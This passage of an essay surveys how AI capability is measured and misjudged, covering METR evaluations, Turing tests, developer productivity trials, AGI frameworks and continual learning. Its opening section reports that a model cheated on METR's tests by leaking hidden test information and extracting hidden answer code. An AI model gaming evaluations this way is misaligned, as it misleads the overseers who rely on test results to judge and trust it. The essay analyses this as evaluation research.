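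METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found a more deliberate kind of exploitation when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the test has more than 100 programming tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

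METR detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested in the same software set-up. On one task, the model submitted unfinished work containing code that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
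|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR considers none of them a robust measurement. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do, and counting it as failure assumes the model couldn't have done the work honestly. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, which matter most for a capable model. Based on other test results and the long-term trend, METR thought GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't far ahead of its rivals.

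Finding a way into the hidden tests takes skill, so the cheating is evidence that the model is good at breaking into systems. A reader who saw only the score would credit it with skill at building software. METR doesn't say that training on checkable results caused the cheating, but it is a plausible cause, since such training rewards a pass however the model gets it, unless somebody notices.

### Which output the premise fits

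The evidence shows that some of AI companies' training and testing rewards LLMs for seeming smart, but not that companies train them mainly for that. How much these rewards matter depends on who or what checks the LLMs' work.

The premise fits conversation, advice, persuasive essays and explanations that a reader can't easily verify, along with scores based on votes, because a better impression can earn a reward without any gain in correctness. The premise fits very poorly where a thorough check decides the reward and the model can't see or tamper with the check, such as when a program has to pass well-designed hidden tests. Public benchmarks fall in between, because a high score may come from ability, memorized answers or a loophole, and a low score may come from an unfair test.

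When a coding assistant finishes a task, it usually returns a changed program and a message describing what it did. Hidden tests may have shaped how it writes programs, and raters how it writes messages. If the message says that everything works and the program then passes a new set of tests, the message adds almost nothing to the evidence.

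## How well people judge a system's ability from its output

Wyeth's argument depends on a second premise, that people are bad at judging an LLM's ability from its output. If people were good at this, rewarding LLMs for seeming intelligent would matter much less. Researchers have tested people's judgement on tasks ranging from identifying the machine in a conversation to estimating how much time it saves.

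### Spotting the machine

In a Turing test, a judge exchanges text messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports one with 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online participants. Each judge chatted with a person and an AI system side by side for five minutes, then chose the one they thought was human. Some LLMs received only a brief instruction to pass as human and background information such as recent news. Others also received a "persona prompt", an instruction to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The test also included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, for comparison.

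The table gives the percentage of games in which the judge chose the AI system over the real person. Guessing would give 50%.

| AI system | Undergraduates | Online participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
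| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The judges picked GPT-4.5 with a persona as the human in 73% of its games. If they had been unable to tell it from a person, they would have picked it about half the time, so they were noticing a real difference and drawing the wrong conclusion from it.

The win rates are a poor measure of what the systems can do. The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate without changing the model, and GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, a far less capable program. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness".

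This is partly because of what the judges asked. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, emotions, humour and the like in 50%, but tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The reasons they cited most often for their verdicts were the witness's writing style and the flow of the conversation. Some judges also took ignorance as a sign that the witness was human, and verdicts based on it were among the most accurate. An LLM could therefore do better on this test of intelligence by hiding what it knew.

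Passing still takes some ability, because an LLM has to stay in character while it answers whatever a stranger types. The judges caught ELIZA in about three games out of four. Longer conversations may have helped them a little. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports that in a 15-minute version with online participants, ELIZA won 17% of its games and LLaMa with a persona won 56%. Both rates were about 10 percentage points lower than among online participants in the five-minute version. The newer GPT-5 won 59%.

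Bergen suspected that LLMs were better at seeming human than at working out how to do so, but this may no longer be true. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, gave GPT-5.2 the same description of the game as the human players and had it write its own persona prompt. They ran the test in Finnish, which they expected to be harder for an LLM because its training text probably contains much less Finnish than English. Of the 36 judges, 17 correctly identified the human, 16 mistook the LLM for the human and 3 were undecided.

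GPT-5.2 passed because the researchers had decided beforehand that it would pass if the judges' accuracy didn't differ significantly from chance. But that criterion is easy to meet in a small study. With only 36 judges, the result is also compatible with people being right about two-thirds of the time.

Half the Finnish judges began by looking at language, for example by treating slang as a sign of a human. Verdicts based on language were wrong more often than right. Questions about memories, feelings and tastes worked better. In some versions of the game, people do somewhat better than chance. *Who are you?* (2026) describes an earlier version in which more than 1.5 million players each chatted for two minutes with either a person or an LLM. They guessed correctly in 60% of the games against an LLM.

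### Guessing what else an LLM can do

Someone who is bad at spotting an LLM could still have a good idea of what it can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) tested the second skill in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Participants estimated how likely an LLM was to answer a question correctly, then saw its answer to a different question and revised their estimate. The study collected nearly 19,000 of these judgements, on questions from 79 tasks.

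For most random pairs of questions, seeing a system's answer to one didn't change people's estimate of whether it could answer the other, which is sensible if the questions have nothing in common. When people did generalise, they were sometimes badly wrong. People who saw Llama-2 70B solve an economics problem became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but it got the sum wrong. It also solved a puzzle about which football players had swapped positions, then failed an almost identical one.

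Both inferences would be reasonable about a person, since anyone who can do the economics can normally do the sum. In Dreyfuss and Raux's study *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people expected an LLM to find the same things difficult that humans do, although it didn't. An earlier study, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), found that people expect an AI's abilities to be highly correlated, as the atomic view of intelligence implies, even after seeing evidence that they aren't.

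A more capable LLM can be less useful if people misjudge what it can do. Vafa and colleagues imagine one LLM that can only do arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who understands the first LLM's limits gives it 100 arithmetic questions, and it gets them all right. She assumes the second can do all mathematics and gives it 100 questions of each of the three kinds. It gets 200 right and 100 wrong. If a wrong answer harms her more than a right one helps her, she is better off with the weaker LLM.

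To see how often real LLMs invite such mistakes, Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model to predict how people's expectations would change, then compared the predictions with what eight LLMs could do. If *b* is the predicted belief that an LLM will answer a question correctly, the score for that question is:

- *b* if the LLM answers correctly
- α × (1 − *b*) if it doesn't

The weight α sets how much wrong answers matter. It is 1 for a user who relies on the LLM whenever she thinks it is more likely right than wrong, and 99 for a user who has to be 99% sure. The study scaled the totals to run from 0 to 1. With α = 1, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569, but with α = 99 it had the worst, 0.379. The study concluded that larger models can give people false confidence.

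But the best score with α = 99 was only 0.392, for the much weaker Alpaca, and its lead over GPT-4 was small enough to be chance. At that weight, the score depends almost entirely on questions the LLM got wrong. The two scores mean that people would have given GPT-4 roughly a 62% chance of being right on the questions it got wrong, and Alpaca about 61%. People would have overestimated both models on those questions by almost the same amount, despite GPT-4's greater ability. All eight LLMs are now old, and people may have since learned more about where LLMs fail.

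People also generally overestimate how accurate an LLM's individual answers are, according to UC Irvine's (2025) account of a study led by the cognitive scientist Mark Steyvers. They overestimate accuracy more when the explanations are longer, according to a summary of the paper (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025). In the capacity-plus-polish model, extra length that doesn't make an answer more accurate is polish.

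### Feeling faster

Users should be better at judging whether an LLM helps them with work they know well. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested this for METR in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen experienced programmers listed real tasks from large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and the researchers then chose at random whether they could use AI for that task. Most who used AI chose the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The programmers did 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

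For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the results work out like this:

| Source of the figure | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Programmers' forecast | 76 |
| Programmers' belief after the study | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

The programmers had recorded their own times for each task, and those times contradicted their overall impression. The 95% confidence interval for the measured result runs from 102 to 139 minutes, so the size of the slowdown is very uncertain. But even at 102 minutes, they were wrong to think AI had saved them time.

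The slowdown may not apply elsewhere. These programmers knew their projects extremely well, and fewer than half had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues say the result doesn't rule out AI helping in other settings, or later models helping in this one. The trial also measured speed, so it doesn't show that the programmers overrated the LLMs' intelligence. But it is a good reason to distrust people who say, as some of Wyeth's readers did, that LLMs have made them several times as productive.

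METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial. This time, tasks took the returning programmers an estimated 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero.

METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because programmers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30–50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided submitting any task that would take him 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. Programmers who worked on something else while an AI agent ran also found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

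Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand, and AI halves the time for five of them, saving him 25% overall. If he keeps three of those five out of the experiment, the saving on the remaining seven tasks is only 14%.

METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low. But this assumes the programmers know which tasks AI speeds up, and the first trial showed that programmers can be wrong about that. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalysed the data, correcting for the missing tasks and people with assumptions that deliberately favoured AI. It estimated a speed-up of about 20%, compared with METR's overall estimate of 6%. If those assumptions are roughly right, AI was saving these programmers time by then, but much less than the most enthusiastic users claim.

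METR surveys people about how much faster AI makes them, but warns that respondents have trouble answering complicated quantitative questions accurately.

### Code written and software released

A programmer can also be right that an LLM speeds up coding and still overestimate how much more software results. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who hadn't. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of saved changes by 40%. The increase was 140% with the addition of coding agents that work alongside the programmer, and 180% with agents that work on their own.

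Much less of this reached users. According to MIT Sloan, developers with AI tools started 50% more projects and made 30% more releases (LeadDev's *AI isn’t making developers more productive* (2026) puts the rise at 20%). More new apps appeared in app stores, but total usage didn't rise.

Demirer and colleagues explain this with a "weak link": AI speeds up part of the work, and people still have to do the rest. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. In a standard economic model with that elasticity, output is

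Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is the work AI does, H is the work people do, and both start at 1. (The equal shares are an assumption, to keep the example simple.) If A rises by 180%, to 2.8, and H stays the same, output rises by only 24%. Even an unlimited amount of AI work would raise it by no more than 26%. A programmer who watches the code pile up is looking at the part of the job where AI helps most.

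Quartz (2026) notes that the study covers public code rather than companies' internal software, and that some of the code may not have shipped yet. Flat usage isn't good evidence that the new apps are bad, because people have limited time for apps.

The extra code also means more work for the people who check it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) reports on a company where AI came to write about 90% of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, so about nine times as many got no human review.

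Reviewers were as likely to accept AI-written changes as other changes, even though the AI-written ones were larger. The changes may have been just as good, or busy reviewers may have let more through. But reviewers left about 9% more comments on the AI-written changes, so they weren't simply approving them without review.

### When the user can't check the answer

Programmers can find out whether their code runs, but someone with no training in physics may have no similar test for a theory he develops over weeks with an LLM that repeatedly calls it a breakthrough. Suppose, for illustration, that one such theory in 10,000 is a breakthrough, and that the LLM praises 95% of the breakthroughs and 50% of the rest. The praise then has a likelihood ratio of 1.9 and raises the probability from 0.01% to about 0.02%. If an LLM often praises bad theories, its praise can't justify much confidence in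 a theory that was very unlikely to begin with.

He could start a new conversation, present the theory as a stranger's and ask for its most serious error. This gives the LLM no author to flatter. But answers from the same LLM aren't independent, so asking it ten times is not like asking ten physicists.

A physicist could judge the theory better. If she would approve 90% of real breakthroughs and only 1% of other theories, her approval would raise the probability that this one is a breakthrough from 0.02% to just under 2%, so it would still probably be wrong. To be convincing, the theory would have to predict a result that existing theories get wrong, and a measurement would have to confirm it.

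### Underrating machines

People also underrate machines, sometimes for the same reason they overrate them. If they judge an LLM by what humans find difficult, they will expect too much of it when it does something hard for a person and too little when it fails at something easy. In Vafa and colleagues' study, the model of people's expectations predicted that seeing an LLM get a basic question about colour right would do little to change their view of its ability in chemistry, but that seeing it get the question wrong was more likely to change it. This makes sense for people, because an adult who doesn't know what colour grass is probably can't do chemistry. But an LLM that miscounts the letters in "strawberry" may still be very good at chemistry.

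In general, the model predicted that a wrong answer would change people's expectations 46% of the time and a right answer 32% of the time. This difference can be reasonable, because a failure is sometimes stronger evidence than a success. It isn't reasonable when the cause of the failure doesn't affect the next task.

People may also penalise errors without allowing much for how hard the task was. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants rated an AI that was supposed to highlight everyone near a railway track. Their ratings fell by about 30 points when the AI missed someone who was barely visible, and by only about 12 points more when the person was easy to see. Participants may have been right to penalise both misses heavily, since a missed person can die however hard they were to see. But anyone who used these ratings to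 judge how well the AI detects people would probably underrate it.

Impressions also go out of date. The METR programmers believed that AI saved them 20% of their time. They were wrong in early 2025, but METR later estimated a saving of 18% for those who returned. One of the programmers wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that he could believe AI had slowed him down a few months earlier, but found this much harder to believe of the newer models. He thought it would be a mistake to cite the result three months later. METR thinks AI probably sped programmers up more in early 2026 than a year before.

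Underrating LLMs can be harder to correct than overrating them, because people who trust an LLM too much keep using it and have a chance to notice its mistakes. Someone who gave up on LLMs after a bad week in 2024 won't see what the newer ones can do, and won't learn from their own work that they are wrong.

### What makes an impression reliable

Expertise does not always help people judge a system's ability. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) found that people who knew more about LLMs were better at detecting them, but such knowledge had no consistent effect in their later test. The METR programmers were experts on their own projects and still misjudged how much AI helped them. Their expertise was in judging whether code was good, and ordinary work does not show programmers whether they would have finished sooner without AI.

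An expert's impression is most useful when she is judging the quality of the work itself and has time to check it. If she also knows which mistakes LLMs tend to make, she can look for those instead of relying on style. In Jones and Bergen's later Turing test, judges were most accurate when they typed nonsense or told the witness (the person or AI being questioned) to ignore its instructions, although the judges who did this may just have been more skilful.

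A check is better when it doesn't depend on the impression it tests. A second reader who hasn't seen the first reader's praise is a better check than one who has. A hidden test of a program, or a record of how long the work took, is better still, provided the LLM can't tamper with it.

How well people judge a system also depends on which tasks they try. Suppose an LLM succeeds at 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones, and half of a user's work is hard. If nine of the ten tasks she tries are easy, she can expect to see it succeed 84% of the time, but across all her work it would succeed only 60% of the time. A user who tries mostly hard tasks, looking for failures, will underestimate how often it would succeed across her work.

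A solicitor deciding whether to use an LLM could pick 20 jobs at random from last year's files and write down what would count as success in each. A colleague could then mark the LLM's work alongside human work, without knowing which was which. If the LLM succeeded at 16 of the 20, its true success rate on such jobs could still plausibly be between 58% and 92%.

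## Which parts of intelligence language models have been found to have

A solicitor who tries an LLM on 20 old jobs learns how often it succeeds, but not which ability it lacks when it fails. Learning that requires listing the parts of intelligence and testing each one separately. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) did this for GPT-4 and GPT-5 in *A Definition of AGI*, using ten abilities adapted from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. They count an AI system as generally intelligent if it matches a well-educated adult's versatility and proficiency, which would earn it a score of 100%. The group of 33 includes Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory, and Gary Marcus, one of the critics who answered the *Nature* article.

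### The scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5

Each ability is worth 10 points.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed flights and dates | 0 | 7 |
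| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address from earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
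| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 got full marks for reading, writing and mathematics, and zero for storing new memories. A teacher who marked its essays would see one of its strengths but have no chance to notice its problem with memory.

Mathematics and reasoning account for 13 of the 30 points that separate the two models. Pictures and sound, which GPT-4 couldn't handle at all in these tests, account for another 10.

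Some of the low scores belong to these two models rather than to LLMs in general. Both lost all four of the points for not making things up, which count towards memory retrieval. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, report that GPT-5 made something up on more than 30% of the questions in one test of this, but that Anthropic's Claude models did so far less often. (Adam Khoja is one of the 33.)

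The scores are also out of date. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and a year later the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed no newer model. Anyone can grade a newer model, because the framework describes tasks instead of fixing a set of questions. The lack of fixed questions makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the test, but two graders could give the same model different totals.

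### The choice of abilities and weights

The case for these ten abilities is that they come from a theory psychologists developed over a century of studying how people's test scores group together, and nearly all the major clinical intelligence tests now reflect that theory. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) traces the list to 16 broad abilities that McGrew described. Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, and split long-term memory into storage and retrieval.

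Splitting storage and retrieval into two entries affects the total because every entry has the same weight. If they had shared one entry, as on McGrew's list, GPT-5 would have scored 61% instead of 57%.

In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to the equal weights. A system could earn 9 points for speed and none for memory storage, and Reynolds questions whether anything that retains nothing between sessions can be generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth but accept that other weights could be reasonable. They also warn that a system scoring 90% overall with no memory storage would have a form of amnesia, so they recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

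*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) uses a geometric mean instead of an ordinary average. A geometric mean multiplies the scores together and takes a root, so one weak ability pulls the result down sharply. In working memory, GPT-5 scored 100% for text, 50% for combining different kinds of input, 25% for images and 0% for sound. The ordinary average of these scores is 43.8%, but the paper's geometric mean is 1.9%. A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, so the calculation must have replaced the zero with a tiny number. Replacing it with 1% would have given a result of about 19%.

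Multiplying makes sense for a task that needs every part, as in the earlier five-part example, but it is too harsh for other tasks. Proofreading a contract, for example, doesn't require good hearing.

Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026) uses a different list. It divides general intelligence into eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. It adds two that combine the others, problem solving and social cognition. Speed isn't on the list, because it depends partly on hardware. Mathematics, reading and writing, which include the abilities on which GPT-5 got full marks, aren't listed separately either.

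Burnell and colleagues proposed scoring a system on each faculty by the percentage of people it outperforms in a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. But the only profiles they published were of hypothetical systems. They considered existing benchmarks inadequate, with large gaps in attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public competition to build better benchmarks.

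### Giving human tests to machines

A test can measure different things in different groups. An English comprehension test measures reading ability among native English speakers, but among French adults it mostly measures how much English they know. Psychologists say a test has measurement invariance between two groups if it measures the same thing in the same way in both. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that validating a test on people can't show that it has measurement invariance between people and machines. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) goes further and calls it an error to treat a machine's score on a human test as strong evidence of a human trait.

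The clearest failures so far involve personality questionnaires. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reviews studies in which LLMs tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, and in which translating the questions changed the scores by 5–20%. Another problem, which *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) notes, is that researchers haven't settled whether an LLM taking a test counts as one individual or a population.

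These findings about personality questionnaires don't transfer directly to ability tests, which have right answers that a model can't reach just by being agreeable. But ability tests can go wrong in other ways. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, a well-known IQ test, people complete a pattern of shapes. According to Khoja and Hiscott, leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they received the puzzles as text instead of images. With text, the best of them beat most people. So the image version, which is used to measure reasoning in people, partly measured visual processing in the models. Some of the points GPT-5 lost for reasoning may therefore need to be counted under visual processing instead.

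Burnell and colleagues avoid part of the difficulty by defining each faculty by what a system can do, regardless of how, so it doesn't matter if a machine remembers a route in a way that no person would. But any test samples only a few of the tasks that an ability covers, so testers still need evidence that machines that do well on some of those tasks tend to do well on the others, as people do.

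### One factor or several

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell and Hao (2023) analysed the scores of 29 LLMs on 27 tasks. They found three factors, reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling, and concluded that LLMs' capabilities aren't a single ability. The three factors related differently to the model's size and to whether developers had trained it to follow instructions.

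Later studies found one dominant factor, but it didn't always explain the scores by itself. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, a single factor fitted the 12 tests poorly, so Ilić and Gignac settled on a strong general factor plus a weaker one for reading, writing and specialist knowledge. This conflicts less with Burnell and Hao's earlier study than it seems to, because models that did well on their comprehension factor also tended to do well on reasoning and language modelling. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports those correlations as 0.51 and 0.43, respectively.

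Model size might explain much of this correlation. The comprehension factor had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). If two abilities each had a correlation of 0.70 with size and nothing else in common, their correlation with each other would be 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49, about what Burnell and Hao found. Size can't be the whole explanation, because their other two factors were less closely related to it. But models also differ in the amount and quality of their training text, and better text could improve many separate abilities. As with people's test scores, a common factor doesn't show that a single mechanism is at work inside any one model.

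A strong general factor can also be a sign that the tests are too similar. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* found that all ten of its benchmarks correlated strongly with the general factor. It treated this as a weakness in how people evaluate LLMs and proposed adding tests of more basic cognitive abilities.

The research organisation Epoch AI rates models on a single scale, its Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026. The index makes progress easy to follow, but the 36-point rise doesn't show which abilities improved.

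### Skills inside one network

Researchers have to look inside a model to learn how that one model is organised. *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, a study at the 2025 NeurIPS machine learning conference, built a network linking cognitive skills, datasets and the modules of LLMs. It examined how skills were distributed across communities of modules, which are groups of modules with more connections to one another than to the rest of the network.

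The modules formed distinct clusters with different patterns of skills. But skills in the LLMs were not as localised as in some animal brains, where particular areas have particular jobs. The study claimed only a partial resemblance to the more distributed brains of birds and small mammals. It also suggested that fine-tuning (further training) should draw on the whole network instead of treating each skill as belonging to a fixed module.

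If that is right, a developer probably can't add a missing ability by finding the module responsible and training only that. Burnell and Hao suspected that improving one of the three abilities they identified could sometimes impair another.

### The missing ability to keep learning

Spread-out storage helps explain why GPT-5 got no points for storing memories. Developers train a network by adjusting its weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit influences another. The same weights hold what the network already knows, so teaching it something new can wipe out old knowledge, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that the brain's hippocampus stores new memories quickly in largely separate groups of neurons, while the neocortex learns slowly. LLMs have no equivalent of the hippocampus, and developers freeze the models' weights before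 release.

Continual learning is lasting improvement from experience after training has ended. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks it is much of what makes people worth employing. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he describes a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher told her that training a model to do this would be easy. Patel replies that other laboratories prepare their slides differently, and that every job is full of such small tasks, so training a model for each would never be worthwhile. People learn them from experience and a few corrections.

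Patel also takes AI companies' spending as evidence that models will not soon be able to learn on the job. The companies pay for training exercises that teach models to use web browsers and Excel, which would be pointless if the models could soon learn such skills at work. This evidence is weak for common tools, because teaching a skill once is cheaper than having every copy of a model learn it. Patel accepts that, but thinks people underestimate how many skills are specific to one company.

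He quotes a related argument by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. Byrnes argues that skilled, enterprising immigrants find a place in a new economy right away, and that an AI with the same abilities would too. He therefore rejects the explanation that businesses are slow to benefit from AI because any new technology takes time to spread. On his argument, slow adoption suggests that AI lacks an ability these immigrants have. But businesses may also be slow to adopt AI for other reasons, such as being unable to check its references or hold it responsible for its mistakes, as they can with an immigrant.

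### Notes instead of learning

A common reply to Patel is that an LLM can write notes. Products such as ChatGPT and Claude already save information about users and later add it to the model's context, the text it can take into account at once. This changes the model's input without changing its weights.

An LLM's context can hold a lot of notes. Suppose an LLM has a context of a million tokens and sets aside half of it for the current task. If it does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of notes on each, it will fill the other half in 50 days. The space could last much longer if the LLM condenses old notes or moves the details into files that it opens only when it needs them. When a new model comes out, it can use the same notes.

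Writing useful notes is harder than storing them. The LLM has to identify what it has learned on the job that a fresh copy would lack, and write it so that the copy will use it only at the right moment. Some lessons are also hard to put into words. "This client wants letters in German" makes a good note, but a description of macrophages on one laboratory's slides might not, because even a person who had read it would probably need to see examples.

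Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strong ability to make up for a weak one. They think long contexts are expensive and won't be enough for work that depends on weeks of experience. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, disagrees. Transformer quotes his prediction that simply scaling up existing systems will produce learning indistinguishable from that of humans.

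The two groups partly disagree about what to test. Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind would test a whole system, including its built-in tools, so notes could count towards its memory. They admit that this is like saying a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. They also point out that if a system can search the internet during a history test, the test no longer measures what it remembers. An LLM with a good notebook could therefore count as having a strong memory by their method, while Hendrycks and colleagues might say that the notebook was masking a weak memory.

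### Learning through copies and successors

An LLM might also learn from its predecessor's experience. In a discussion with Byrnes, one commenter imagined a million copies of a model each working for a week, after which developers would train the next model on what the copies had learned. Human knowledge has grown similarly, with each generation teaching the next.

Byrnes doubted that this would work for long. He argued that training an LLM on everything it wrote wouldn't make it smarter. Letting it think for a while and training only on its conclusions might help a little, but some conclusions would be wrong, and the next model would be confident in them and make further mistakes based on them. He expected the models to get worse in the long run.

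Another commenter replied that it would be different if the copies did experiments or had people review their work. If each round of conclusions depends on the previous one and 5% of the steps are wrong, only 36% of the chains of reasoning are free of errors after 20 rounds. If a check catches and corrects nine errors in ten, that figure rises to 90%. Byrnes's argument is therefore strong for subjects where nobody can check the conclusions, but much weaker for those where an experiment or a proof can check them.

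One of Patel's readers suggested that a large group of agents could notice what they were bad at, build training exercises for it and update the model they share. They might need 1,000 times as much experience as a person to learn a job, but with tens of thousands of copies they could still learn it sooner. The reader added that the agents couldn't learn to win a war by fighting 1,000 of them. Even where the method worked, the skill wouldn't show that any one agent was good at learning from experience.

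### Attempts at continual learning

By early 2026, researchers had built networks that change some of their weights while in use. Transformer describes two designs from Google. Titans keeps its main network frozen and adds a small memory module that updates itself when something surprising happens. Nested Learning combines layers that can change immediately with slower ones that preserve older knowledge.

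HOPE, a model with the second design, beat standard networks on several benchmarks. But it had at most 1.3 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading LLM, and Google's tests didn't show whether it could learn new skills in realistic settings. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, thought the design probably just made the model forget a little less. He said a system with human-level learning would have to collect its own training data, work out what problem it was facing, and learn from it without forgetting earlier lessons.

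Predictions about continual learning varied widely. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, expected a satisfying solution during 2026. Patel expected companies to release something they would call continual learning that year, but thought that matching people could take another five to ten years. Khoja and Hiscott thought it would take one breakthrough, about as large as the one behind the first reasoning models, and that ordinary research could fill the other gaps in GPT-5's scores. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a public model would score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later said that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast. In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues wrote that many systems still learned only during training or within their context.

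### Short-term and long-term fluid intelligence

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks LLMs have a lot of crystallised intelligence and less fluid intelligence. He divides fluid intelligence into a short-term kind, which is the ability to adapt to something new within a task, and a long-term kind, which is roughly how much a system improves from a given amount of experience over a longer period. He thinks LLMs are relatively better at the short-term kind.

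The distinction between crystallised and fluid intelligence gives another reason why people overrate LLMs. Time and memory limit how much a person can learn, so someone who knows a great deal has probably learned it efficiently. Those limits are much looser for LLMs, so an LLM's knowledge is much weaker evidence that it learns efficiently.

Greenblatt's distinction also reveals a gap in the memory tests. Hendrycks and colleagues test storage by asking a system to recall a shopping list, summarise yesterday's draft of a novel or apply a formatting rule from earlier in the week. An LLM with good notes could do all of this, and might get 10 out of 10 for storage, without getting much better at its job from month to month. DeepMind's list comes closer to capturing the difference because it separates learning (acquiring knowledge or skill) from memory (keeping it).

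One critic thought LLMs might just lack practice at long tasks. Few of their training tasks last for days, so they have rarely had to adapt over such a long period. Greenblatt replied that a person who had only done varied school projects of about eight hours could probably manage a year-long project, after struggling at first. The critic, who had taught philosophy, remembered students who had trouble with long essays partly because they had only written short ones. Both agreed that people need far fewer examples than LLMs do, but disagreed about how much of the difficulty with long tasks comes from inexperience.

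An employer could test long-term learning by giving an LLM and a new employee the same unfamiliar job for two months, with the same corrections and permission to keep notes. Suppose the employee's mistakes became rare, while the LLM never repeated a corrected mistake but made new ones of the same kind as often as in the first week. This would show that the LLM could store what people told it, but not that it could learn the job.

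## Whether ability carries over to unfamiliar tasks, and what models' internals show

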